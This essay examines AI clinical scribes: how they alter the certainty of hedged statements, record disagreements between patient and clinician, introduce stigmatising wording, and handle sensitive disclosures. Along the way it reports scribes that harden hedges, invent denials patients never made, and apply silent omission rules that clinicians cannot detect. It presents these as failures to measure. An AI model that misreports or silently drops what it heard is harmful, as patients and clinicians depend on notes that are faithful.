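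Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Clinical text can also be rewritten several times, from draft to referral letter to handover summary, but those are different tasks and a person may check the text in between, so the rate may not double there.

Models also tend to broaden claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research. They checked whether the summaries turned results about a study's participants into statements about people in general, moved past findings into the present tense, or turned descriptions into recommendations. For a set of 100 medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing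 a broadened claim as summaries by human experts. Claude models were an exception, and their summaries of abstracts didn't differ significantly from the originals.

Many of these broader claims still contained "may" or "suggests", so they weren't necessarily more confident. But a scribe could easily broaden a statement in the same way. It might record "I took ibuprofen last week" as "takes ibuprofen", which turns past use into current use.

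Peters and Chin-Yee also found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Du and colleagues used a more specific instruction, to keep hedged statements hedged, and it helped. The two studies measured different things, but a developer would be unwise to assume that telling a model to be accurate is enough.

None of these experiments used conversations. Speech has more false starts and changes of mind than a radiology report, so a scribe may do worse, though it may do better if its developers have trained it for the task.

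### Do clinicians put the hedges back?

Zhou, Guo and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied how clinicians edit hedges in AI drafts. Their paper, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the final notes, using 62,811 pairs of note sections. They searched for 536 hedging terms and focused on sentences that clinicians had reworded, leaving aside those they had deleted or written from scratch.

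Within the reworded text, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. Most sections (84%) had no hedging before or after the edits. Of the 6,568 sections scored for the direction of the edits, 3,440 became less certain, 2,516 became more certain and 612 had no net change. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times.

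The study didn't compare either the drafts or the edited versions with the conversation, so we can't tell from it whether the clinicians were correcting overconfident drafts. If a doctor said "likely" during the visit and changed it to "possibly" when editing, the draft was faithful, and the doctor either had a second thought or was more cautious in writing.

The word list also has 386 terms that signal uncertainty and only 46 that signal certainty, and it includes words as ordinary as "or" and "if". The second most common swap was from "or" to "if", which may have nothing to do with confidence.

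The reworded text was also longer, averaging 5.45 words per section, up from 3.8, and longer text will contain more of almost any kind of word. On those averages, the rate of hedging barely changed, from about 2.9 terms per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. The added length doesn't explain the swaps from "likely" to "possibly", but 71 swaps are few among so many notes.

Dermatologists and rheumatologists tended to edit the text to make it less certain, while urologists and endocrinologists tended to make it more certain. A scribe that was cautious by default might therefore suit some departments but not others. Anyone using such edits as training data would also need the conversation.

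### How likely is "likely"?

Replacing "likely" with "possibly" is a large change. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people put "likely" at 72% on average, "probable" at 70% and "possible" at 43%. Four chatbots gave similar figures for "likely", from 67% to 74%, but their averages for "possible" ranged from 14% to 56%. A model that rewords a hedge may therefore use a word to mean one probability when the reader takes it to mean another.

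People also disagree with one another, which averages don't show. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. Some may think even a 10% chance of an avalanche is high. Doctors worried about a rare but dangerous disease might use "likely" just as flexibly.

A scribe should keep the speaker's own word where it can, because a synonym may shift the meaning and a percentage would add precision the speaker never offered. If the clinician says "about one in five", the note can use that figure.

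### Can a note hedge too much?

Some clinicians would like scribes to hedge more. In interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and wanted drafts to be cautious by default. They also thought phrases such as "low suspicion" could give them some legal protection.

A defensive hedge can still be informative. "Low suspicion of a clot, as the leg is not swollen" gives the next doctor an opinion and a reason for it. But "A clot cannot be excluded" is true of many sore legs, and protects the writer more than it helps the reader. Patients also read notes, and Zhou and colleagues cite research suggesting that patients may see unexplained uncertainty as indecision or poor care.

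Too many hedges can also make the conclusion hard to find. The note needs to keep the doctor's level of confidence, but not every word that expressed it. If a doctor says "I think, you know, it's probably a virus", writing "probably viral" is enough.

A scribe that added caution by default would attribute doubts to clinicians who had none. This can be dangerous, as in Anderson and colleagues' sepsis case, where a firm plan became tentative. Clinicians who want a more cautious note can add hedges that reflect their own judgement when they edit the draft.

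### A small certainty scale

A note is calibrated if its reader is as sure of each statement as somebody who heard the visit. To test this, a reviewer needs a way to score certainty. Nobody has validated the scale below, but it is small enough to use by hand.

| Level | Claims | Tests and treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn or rejected |
| 1 | Possible ("maybe", "could be") | An option |
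| 2 | Probable ("likely", "I think so") | Decided on or ordered |
| 3 | Stated as fact | Done |

The reviewer gives each statement one level for the visit and another for the note, then subtracts:

shift = level in the note − level in the visit

The shift is positive if the scribe hardened the statement and negative if it was softened. If the note leaves out a statement, the reviewer counts an omission and gives no score, unless the statement was withdrawn, in which case leaving it out scores 0.

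Here is the scale applied to the hedged and withdrawn statements in the invented visit about aching legs, along with the blood test for comparison:

| Statement | Visit | Bad note | Good note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aches began after he started the statin | 1: "maybe" | 3: "began after he started atorvastatin" | 1: "may have begun after he started atorvastatin" |
| The statin is causing the aches | 1: he thinks it could be | 3: "Statin-induced myalgia" | 1: "He thinks the statin could be the cause" |
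| X-ray of the legs | 0: the doctor suggested it, then dropped it | 2: "ordered" | 0: left out |
| Creatine kinase test | 2: ordered | 2: "ordered" | 2: "ordered" |
| **Shifts up / down** | | **3 / 0** | **0 / 0** |

The score for the statin uses the patient's view. The bad note leaves out the doctor's doubt, so the reviewer would count that separately as an omission.

Evaluators should count upward and downward shifts separately because they can cancel out. If a draft turned "maybe" into "probably" and the blood test from "ordered" into "could be considered", the average shift would be zero, but the reader would be misled twice. Belem and colleagues found this pattern when models rewrote scientific findings. With added instructions, including one to preserve certainty, upward and downward changes became about equally common, but around 40% of the outputs still changed.

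Some checklists mainly test for overconfidence. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on whether a summary keeps the certainty of its source. Four cover only overstatement, one covers whether words like "likely" and "possible" match the source, and one covers attribution. A scribe could do well on most of these questions by hedging everything.

Reviewers won't always agree on the levels. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts was more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A clinic would need written examples for each level and shouldn't give much weight to a single one-level difference between "possible" and "probable".

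A small shift can also do more harm than a large one. Changing antibiotics for sepsis from "ordered" to "an option" is a shift of only one level, while the bad note's claim about when the aches began is off by two levels. A reviewer should therefore rate how serious each shift is as well as count it.

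## How should a note record a disagreement between patient and clinician?

The man with the aching legs thinks his statin could be the cause, and his doctor doubts it. The note has to keep his hedge, and also show that they disagreed and who held which view.

### Four kinds of disagreement

A patient and a clinician can disagree about what happened, what caused it or what to do about it. The patient may also contradict a relative or the existing record. The next reader needs different information in each case:

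| Disagreement over | Invented example | What the next reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | He says he takes his tablets every day, but the pharmacy last refilled them in spring | Both accounts, the source of each, and a way to check |
| The cause | He suspects the statin and she doubts it | Each view with its reason, and what might settle the question |
| What to do | She recommends an operation and he would rather wait | What she offered, what he decided and why, and the plan in the meantime |
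| A relative's account or the chart | He says he fell once and his daughter says three times | Who gave each account, and the date of any chart entry |

A clinician is better placed to judge some disagreements than others. When she and a patient disagree about a cause, she has training that he lacks. When they disagree about whether he took his tablets, she wasn't there, and she is inferring from evidence such as a blood result or a pharmacy record. The note should include that evidence but no judgment of his honesty. If they disagree about treatment, a patient who is able to make his own decisions decides whether it goes ahead, but his decision doesn't settle whether the choice is wise.

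Joining two true statements with "but" can imply a doubt that neither one states. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "reports adherence to meds but doesn't know Lasix dosing". The "but" hints that the patient isn't taking Lasix, a drug that removes excess fluid. Many people take a tablet every day without knowing its strength, so "Says he takes Lasix daily. Unsure of the dose" would be fairer and just as useful to a pharmacist.

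A conflict between the patient and the chart is probably the easiest kind for a scribe to hide. Suppose the chart lists a penicillin allergy and the patient says he has since taken penicillin without trouble. Recording only his account could remove a real allergy from the chart, while recording only the chart's could leave a false one there for years. Recording both leaves the question to someone who can arrange a test. Fox and colleagues gave none of their three scribes a patient record, so their census didn't test how scribes handle such conflicts.

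If the patient and clinician come to agree during the visit, the statement is no longer contested. If the man had said that his doctor had convinced him, the note could give only her view. But a scribe shouldn't infer agreement from silence, because people can stop arguing without changing their minds.

### The statin line, four ways

Here are four ways to write the disputed line. In each case the rest of the note is correct, including the creatine kinase test and the instruction to keep taking the statin until the result is back.

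| Version | Text | What a reader might do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's view dropped | "Leg aches. Statin unlikely to be the cause, as the dose is low." | Renew the prescription without asking whether he still suspects it or has stopped taking it |
| Views blended | "Leg aches, possibly due to statin." | Assume that the doctor suspects the statin, and switch him to another drug |
| Doubting verb | "Claims his statin is causing leg aches, despite low dose." | Decide that he blames his medicines for everything, and take his next complaint less seriously |
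| Both views attributed | "He thinks the statin could be causing his leg aches, which may have begun after he started it. I doubt this because the dose is low. Not settled." | Check the result, ask whether he is still taking the statin, and reopen the question |

The first version records the doctor's view accurately, and a busy clinician might well write it, but it omits the patient's suspicion of the statin. A normal test result wouldn't rule out the drug, because statins can cause muscle aches without raising creatine kinase. A doctor who knew of the patient's suspicion might then suggest a few weeks without the statin, but would have less reason to do so if the note said only "unlikely".

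The blended version puts the patient's "possibly" under "assessment", where a reader will take it as the clinician's view. It is easy to sign because it sounds fair. The version with "claims" wrongly casts doubt on the patient's honesty. It also changes his "could be" to "is", which makes him look more stubborn than he was.

The fourth version is much longer than the others, and a GP who wants to read a note in 20 seconds wouldn't want many lines like it. A shorter one would do: "He wonders about the statin (timing). I doubt it (low dose). Unresolved." Only disagreements that could affect later care need to be recorded this way.

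None of the versions includes the patient agreeing to keep taking the statin. The doctor told him to, and he didn't reply, so "advised to continue" is right and "agreed to continue" would be made up.

### Does the wording change what readers do?

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment published in 2018, in which 413 medical students and residents at an American teaching hospital each read one of two notes about an invented patient. He was a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but in the neutral one he "still has 10/10 pain", while in the other he was "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

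Readers of the second note had more negative attitudes towards him, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his pain treatment, and those who read the second note treated his pain less aggressively, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for those who read the neutral note.

We can't tell from this study how much harm a single "insists" does, because the two notes differed in about 20 places. The negative note also included irrelevant details, such as the patient's girlfriend having her shoes on the bed. The researchers took the negative wording from real records, but a typical note would contain less of it.

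Readers also disagreed about quotation marks. Some thought quoting the patient showed empathy, while others thought it marked him as poor or implied that he was making things up. A scribe should probably quote patients only when their exact words matter, and avoid putting quotation marks around a single word, because "She had a 'reaction' to the drug" suggests that she didn't have one.

Loaded wording can also affect software that reads notes. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia (a condition of widespread pain that no test can confirm). They inserted up to 21 phrases that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient, then had each model choose a treatment. The models tended to choose less intensive care, and even one phrase produced a significant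 shift. Phrases expressing doubt changed the treatment most. The wording affected treatment much more than the patient's race, age or gender did.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the worst-affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less, apparently because the models were poor at spotting the loaded phrases. A clinic therefore can't count on later software to correct for the bias in a note.

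One weakness of the experiment is that its scoring treats more care as better. For knee pain, the top score went to ordering a scan and referring the patient to a surgeon, which not every patient with knee pain needs. Some pairs of phrases also differed in more than tone. The patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral version but "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in the other, and a doctor might reasonably treat those two descriptions differently. The effect of wording alone is therefore probably smaller than the study suggests, though changing "still has" to "is insisting" adds no medical information.

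### Whose word do clinicians doubt?

Clinicians use doubting words about some patients more than others. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credit. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients* describes a 2021 study that looked for signs of this in more than 9,000 notes from one clinic. The researchers counted judgement words such as "claims" and "insists", quotation marks, and phrases that attribute a statement to the patient, such as "she reports".

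All three were more common in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients. The gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted for differences between physicians, but notes about Black patients still had 25% higher odds of containing a judgement word and 48% higher odds of containing a quotation. Notes about women were more likely than notes about men to contain quotations, but no more likely to contain judgement words.

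Somnath Saha, one of the researchers, accepts that attributing a statement to a patient is often just good practice. But "if it's just benign word use, why would we see a difference" between groups of patients, he asked in comments to Johns Hopkins Medicine. Developers should therefore aim for a scribe that uses the same verb for every patient's account of, say, a headache.

In a much larger later study, Saha, Beach and colleagues searched 13 million notes by 12,027 clinicians in one American health system. This time they ignored quotations and ordinary attribution, because clinicians often use both without expressing doubt. They counted explicit terms such as "claims", "adamant", "malingering" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account), and trained software to judge the context. For example, they counted "he insists he has stopped drinking" but not "he insists on being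 seen by a cardiologist".

Only 0.82% of the notes contained such a term. After adjustment for age, insurance, diagnoses and other factors, the odds of a note containing one were 29% higher for Black patients than for White patients, 15% lower for Asian patients and about the same for Hispanic patients. The study can't show which of the doubts were justified, and the researchers don't want to stop clinicians from recording real ones. They prefer a specific statement, such as "patient is uncertain of some details", to a label like "poor historian" that stays with the patient. They also want developers to consider programming AI note-writing tools to avoid hinting that a patient is lying.

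### Who adds the loaded words?

One large study found that clinicians added more stigmatising words to AI drafts than they removed. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 pairs of note sections, each made up of an AI draft and its signed version, for 251 terms that earlier research had classed as stigmatising. The study came from the University of California, Irvine, team that studied hedging.

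At least one listed term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed sections. Clinicians added terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every term from 2,371. In total, they removed 4,014 mentions and added 7,253.

These results depend heavily on the list. A few ordinary words account for most of the matches:

| Term | Mentions in drafts | Mentions in signed sections |
|---|---|---|
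| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| unsure | 1,841 | 1,594 |
| failure | 1,507 | 1,663 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | at most 38 | 1,148 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

"Control" makes up more than a third of the mentions in drafts. In a clinic it usually refers to blood pressure, diabetes or pain, and "failure" is often part of "heart failure". The list also includes "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease.

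"States" and "apparently" account for about three-quarters of the net increase after editing. "Apparently" can sound sceptical, but it can also mean that the clinician heard something second-hand. "States" may just be a habit of people who learned to write "patient states". Clinicians also used "declined" more often than the scribes did, perhaps in some cases to add a decision that the draft had left out. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare either version with the conversation, so we can't tell.

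The more openly judgemental terms were rare. Clinicians added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian" 11 times, and they removed "unpleasant" 20 times and "drunk" 13 times. "Refused" is the clearest sign of a problem, since clinicians added it 109 times and removed it only 12 times. There is often a fairer substitute, such as "declined the scan because of the cost", which gives the next doctor the patient's reason without suggesting, as "refused the scan" does, that the patient is difficult.

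The study shows that a clinician's review won't reliably make a note more neutral, though it doesn't show that clinicians stigmatise patients more than scribes do.

### When attribution counts as stigma

The list also includes words that a faithful note needs. "Believes" and "states" show whose claim is being recorded, and "unsure" records a patient's doubt. If a developer penalised a scribe for every listed word, the scribe could most easily improve its score by changing "he believes the statin is causing his aches" to "the statin is causing his aches". The note would look less stigmatising, but it would present a contested statement as fact.

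Researchers don't agree about these words either. Huang and colleagues give an example of disparaging language in which a patient "has decided he has fibromyalgia" after a Google search. Their neutral alternative is that he "believes he may have fibromyalgia", but a search with the list used by Zhou and colleagues would flag "believes". "States" counts as a judgement word in the 2021 clinic study but isn't among the explicit terms in the later study by Beach and colleagues.

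These choices have a large effect on the results. That later study found stigmatising language in 0.82% of notes. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, which used a short list of well-documented terms about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, found it in about 2.5% of hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on note type. Real differences between hospitals can hardly explain a range that wide. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of the field, found that definitions and measurement methods varied between studies.

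Asking what a word adds is a better test than checking it against a list. "He thinks" shows who holds the view and roughly how firmly. "He claims" also implies that the writer doubts him. If that doubt appears only in the verb, the scribe has added its own opinion. If the doctor did express doubt, the note can say so directly and give the reason.

"Believes" can also be the wrong verb. Writing that a patient "believes" his knee hurts treats a symptom he can feel as a theory. The verb is much better suited to his view of what is causing the pain.

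### Denials nobody made

A scribe can also record a disagreement that never took place. In one simulated visit in the census by Fox and colleagues, a patient reported inflamed knees, and the clinician examined them and found swelling and redness. One scribe wrote that the patient denied swelling and redness.

The census has 16 findings of this kind, 13 of them critical under its clinical rubric. They came from two of the three products and only four consultations, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. The reviewing models accepted 14.4% of all proposed errors in which a scribe turned a report into a denial or the reverse, slightly above the census average. These errors are easier to check than most, because the transcript usually shows whether the patient said yes or no.

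Recording a denial the patient never made does more damage than omitting a symptom. If the note also contains the doctor's findings, the next reader will see that the patient denied having swollen knees even though the doctor saw the swelling. Because of the software's mistake, that reader may conclude that the patient is confused or dishonest, start to doubt the rest of the history, and label the patient a poor historian.

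"Denies" is standard medical shorthand for "says he doesn't have", though patients who read their notes may take it as an accusation. "No swelling" under the history heading means the same and sounds less accusatory. A scribe should write either form only when somebody asked the question and the patient answered no. One group of census findings includes negative answers to questions nobody had asked.

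Fox and colleagues didn't look for biased or stigmatising language, and they point out that it could still be present. We therefore can't use the census to estimate how often scribes write "claims" when the patient said something.

### Who should have the last word?

One response to testimonial injustice would be to give the patient's and the clinician's accounts equal space. This would protect patients whose views are now left out of the record, but it would also fill notes with material nobody needs. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* argues that clinicians can have good reasons to set aside parts of what a patient tells them. It quotes a doctor whose patients mention things like an elbow that hurts when they eat lettuce. The doctor has to listen to all of it, because something important may come next, but doesn't have to write it all down.

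Giving both views equal space could also suggest that they have equal support when one has very little. When a patient thinks that a vaccine gave him diabetes, the note should record his view if it affects what care he will accept in future. The note doesn't need to give his view as much space as the doctor's reasoning, but it should state the view accurately, attribute it to him and include his reason.

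Others would let the clinician's assessment take precedence, since the clinician signs the note and is responsible for it. Ursin and Salloch think the central question for physicians' autonomy is whether physicians keep control over how the record represents the visit, which requires being able to understand and revise a draft without extra work. That is a good argument for giving the clinician the final say on the diagnosis and the plan, but a weaker one for giving her the final say on what the patient felt or said, because signing the note doesn't mean she knows more about his pain than he does.

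It also gives the scribe no authority of its own. The draft should therefore include both views, and the doctor, as the note's editor, can remove the man's suspicion about the statin if she judges that it isn't worth keeping.

The patient could also review the note. *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice* describes workshops that University of Oxford researchers ran in March 2025 with eight members of the public. Some wanted to check or sign off AI-written notes because they trusted them less than a GP's own. Others wanted to see what the GP had changed in the AI draft. The participants also recognised that this could make more work for practices. Eight volunteers can't show what most patients want, but patient review has a clear advantage because the patient is the person most likely to spot a false denial or a missing "maybe".

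However, patients forget what they said, just as doctors do, and some would like to remove an opinion that is accurate but unwelcome. A patient's review works best for the parts of the note that report the patient's own words. The patient should be able to add a reply to the doctor's opinion but not rewrite it.

### The American right to disagree in writing

US law is much the same. Under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health information, patients can ask a healthcare provider or insurer to amend their records. The organisation may require a written request with a reason. It has 60 days to act, and can take another 30 if it gives the patient a written explanation for the delay.

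The organisation can refuse to make the change if it considers the record accurate and complete, or in most cases if somebody else created the entry. It must then explain the refusal in writing and tell the patient how to complain.

A patient who still objects can file a statement of disagreement. The organisation may set a reasonable limit on its length and may write a rebuttal, but must give the patient a copy of any rebuttal. It must attach or link the request, the refusal, the statement and any rebuttal to the disputed entry. Whenever it discloses that entry, it must include these documents or an accurate summary of them. If the patient doesn't write a statement, they can ask the organisation to send the original request and the refusal with any future disclosure of the entry.

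The rule lets patients add their account to the record, but it doesn't give them a right to have the clinician's deleted. Even when the organisation agrees to an amendment, it can make it by linking the correction to the original entry.

The strength of a patient's request to change the note may depend on how the scribe attributed the statement. "I doubt this because the dose is low" is an accurate record of the doctor's opinion, so the clinic could refuse to change it even if the statin later proved to be the cause. The patient would have a better case against "claims his statin is causing leg aches", because he said only that it could be. But without the recording, he would find it hard to persuade the clinic of that.

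A statement of disagreement also comes late. Another doctor may act on the note before the patient has read it. Once the statement is attached, a doctor in a hurry may not open it, and software that summarises the chart may leave it out. The man with the aching legs would be better off if the first draft had recorded what he thought.

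## What should happen to sensitive details?

The man with the aching legs might be glad that his record includes his view of the statin, but less glad that it includes his remark about drinking more since his divorce. A scribe can harm him by recording that remark, even accurately, or by leaving it out.

Many sensitive details can both help and harm a patient in this way. If a woman tells her doctor that her partner hit her, a dated note may help her get a court order against him, and the next doctor who sees a bruise will know what to ask. But if he can open her online record, the same note may put her in more danger. An anaesthetist who knows that a patient drinks heavily can watch for withdrawal after an operation, but a life insurer may hold the drinking against the patient. A note about depression could lead to treatment, or be used against the patient in a custody dispute. The case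 for recording immigration status is usually weaker, because it seldom changes treatment and the patient could lose a great deal if the wrong person read it.

### Who can read the note?

In the United States, the patient is often one of the first people to read a clinical note. Rules under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bar healthcare providers from unreasonably blocking access to electronic health information, and many clinics release a note to the patient's online portal as soon as the clinician signs it. A provider can withhold a note from a patient to protect someone's life or physical safety, but not just because it would be upsetting. It can also withhold information if the patient asks.

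Clinicians sometimes write notes without the patient in mind. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*. One doctor told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, but wrote in the note that the mass was "concerning". "I would never say that to her," the doctor said. Patients with online access to their records could read such a note the same evening.

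Other people may have access to the portal too. Some adults give a relative or carer a proxy login. Parents can usually see a young child's record, though many states let teenagers consent to some kinds of care, such as sexual health care, and keep it private. A scribe could easily undo that privacy by putting a teenager's question about contraception into the note for a sore throat. A provider can refuse to deal with a representative it reasonably believes is abusing the patient, but that doesn't stop a partner who knows the patient's password from reading the record.

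Clinicians can generally share notes with one another for treatment without asking the patient, and health insurers can get what they need to pay a claim. Employers and life insurers usually need the patient's written authorisation, though people applying for life insurance often have to sign one. Courts can order a provider to hand over records.

US law gives extra protection to two kinds of record:

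| Record | What it covers | Can the patient read it? | Can other clinicians read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visit note | Most of what a scribe drafts, including a family doctor's note about depression or drinking | Yes, usually online | Yes, for treatment |
| Psychotherapy notes | A mental health professional's notes on a counselling conversation, kept separate from the rest of the record | The patient has no right to | Usually only with the patient's written authorisation |
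| Substance-use treatment records | Records from federally assisted programmes that offer diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use | Yes | Usually with the patient's written consent, which can cover all future treatment |

These protections depend much more on where the patient said something and how the provider stores it than on the subject. The man told his doctor about his drinking during an ordinary visit, so his remark gets no special protection. If he had said it at a specialist alcohol clinic, nobody could normally use the record against him in court without his consent or a special court order.

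Therapists can also lose the protection by accident. Psychotherapy notes don't include diagnoses, symptoms, medicines, treatment plans or summaries of progress, which are most of what a scribe is designed to write. If a scribe files its account of a session in the general record, that account is an ordinary note. This matters more as scribes spread to therapy. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that providers are increasingly recording sessions.

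England gives clinicians somewhat more room to withhold information than the United States does. Since late 2023, GP practices have had to offer patients online access to new entries, mainly through the NHS App, but a practice can hide an entry from online view and keep it in the record that clinicians use. The law also lets a practice withhold information that is likely to cause serious harm to somebody's mental health, whereas the American test for a patient's own access covers only life and physical safety. In both countries, somebody has to identify a sensitive detail before the patient's partner can see it.

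### Do patients hold back when a scribe is recording?

Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, describe a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms. The patient declines the scribe because they don't want the question recorded. The doctor replies, "I rely on this technology", and asks whether there is a specific concern. The patient gives in, and later says no when the doctor asks about any other questions. Even a perfect note of that visit would omit the patient's main worry.

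Patients may hesitate to mention substance abuse, domestic abuse or mental health struggles when they know that an AI is processing the recording, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. Nobody yet knows how often this happens. The warning comes from the university's review by Seuren, Williams and Cresswell, but only 13 of the 27 articles in the review were empirical studies, and the reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks rests largely on editorials and perspectives, as Medical Economics reports.

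Most survey figures on self-censorship are patients' predictions of their own behaviour. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients in New York who had already had a visit with a scribe. For a routine physical, 63.1% said the scribe wouldn't change their behaviour. However, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. The patients were paid volunteers from a research app, and most had a college degree.

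*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 54 patients in the waiting room of a British fracture clinic. It found that 29.6% expected to be less open with a scribe listening, while 44.4% disagreed. Fracture patients may have less to hide from their doctor than people with a drug problem, so this result doesn't contradict the higher figures from New York.

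In a much larger Stanford study, *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 patients after visits with a scribe. The responses were more positive, with about 70% finding the scribe helpful and 74% wanting it again. But a patient could find a scribe helpful and still have withheld something, and the survey included no questions about privacy or trust. Its response rate is also unknown, and 60% of the respondents were 70 or older.

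Clinicians have seen patients become guarded, which is closer to evidence of real behaviour. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors described patients whose openness seemed to depend on the scribe. One patient asked for it to be off even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. *voy a pausar* (drgigimagan, 2026), by an American doctor who often sees patients in Spanish, describes patients who glance at the computer and shorten their answers, then visibly relax when the doctor pauses the scribe.

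Other clinicians expected this problem and didn't find it. One in *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health* worried that patients with eating disorders would be less open, but decided after trying the scribe that the worry had been "my own perceived thoughts". Both kinds of report are weak evidence, because clinicians can notice when a patient hesitates but may not know when a patient conceals something.

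None of these studies measured whether recording makes patients withhold information. Researchers would need to compare similar visits with and without a recording, then ask patients in confidence what they had left out. The comparison would also need to account for patients who already withhold things from doctors who type. An AI scribe could make some visits more private. Ursin and Salloch point out that it can replace the human scribe who would otherwise be in the room during an intimate examination.

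### Five things a scribe could do

Once a patient has said something sensitive, a scribe can record it in full, record it in general terms, leave it out, or ask the clinician. The clinician can also stop the recording before the patient says it.

| Option | What the signing clinician knows | What a later reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Record everything | The detail is in the draft, and she can delete it | Everything the patient said, whoever the reader is |
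| Drop it silently | Only what she remembers | Nothing, not even that something is missing |
| Use general terms | The draft has a vaguer version, which she can check if she remembers the original | Enough to ask about it, if the wording is good |
| Hold it back and ask | The exact remark, and that she has to decide | Whatever she decided to include |
| Stop recording | What she heard, and that the draft doesn't cover it | Whatever she wrote by hand |

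Recording everything doesn't necessarily lead to more care, though it is the easiest option to test and for a vendor to defend. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual visits in Massachusetts. Notes written with an AI scribe recorded more psychiatric symptoms than the others, yet the odds of a referral, a new psychiatric diagnosis or an antidepressant were 17% lower than in visits at the same time without a scribe. The study can't show that scribes caused either difference, but it does show that a clinic could record more about its patients' mental health without treating more of them.

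A general term can replace a sensitive detail if it keeps what the next reader needs to act on. If a patient avoids hospital because she is undocumented, the scribe can write "afraid to go to hospital, discuss before referring", so that a colleague knows what to do without learning her immigration status. But a general term can also sound more serious than the detail it replaces. "Substance use" is vaguer than "drinking more", and a reader may wrongly assume that the patient took drugs.

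Asking the clinician leaves the decision to the person who heard the remark and can judge whether it matters. The prompt should appear next to the draft, outside the note, and quote the patient's words. The Toronto researchers suggest something similar for remarks about relatives and friends, who never agreed to the recording. The main drawback is that prompts take attention. A doctor who gets ten per visit will start clicking through them, so a clinic would need to limit prompts to a short list of topics. The software should not let the doctor sign the note until she has answered every prompt.

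Stopping the recording gives the patient the most privacy, but someone has to anticipate the disclosure. The doctor who writes as drgigimagan pauses before any conversation about immigration, housing or partner violence. Some of the Toronto doctors don't mention the scribe at all when they expect a sensitive visit. In New York, clinicians described using a "gut feeling" to identify patients who wouldn't like the scribe. A doctor's guess about who has something to hide may be wrong, and may be influenced by the patient's accent or skin colour. Telling every patient at the start that the recording can be paused would be fairer, and would also let patients who don't look worried ask for a pause.

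Pausing the scribe also means the clinician must write that part of the note from memory. If she forgets to do so, or forgets to restart the scribe, the record of a sensitive visit may be worse than that of a routine one. Huang and colleagues suggest that each note should show whether the clinician used a scribe, and which one. Marking the exact moment of a pause is riskier, because a suspicious partner could infer that the patient said something private, so that mark belongs in the clinician's copy of the draft.

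### Is a silent rule the worst option?

Suppose a vendor sets its scribe to drop remarks about alcohol unless the doctor asked about drinking. If a note doesn't mention alcohol, the patient may never have brought it up, the scribe may have followed its rule, or the speech software may have missed the words. The doctor can't tell which unless she remembers the remark, and clinicians are poor at noticing omissions. Anyone auditing the scribe would struggle too, and the vendor could excuse almost any embarrassing gap as discretion. Testers in Ontario found that scribes already miss details about mental health by accident.

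This argument is strong, but it proves less than it seems to. Doctors have always left sensitive things out of notes without saying so. If the scribe asks the doctor and she decides to omit the remark, a later reader will see the same note as under the silent rule, but someone who was there will have made the choice and can explain it. Adding "sensitive information withheld" to the note wouldn't help either, because that phrase alone could prompt an abusive partner to ask questions.

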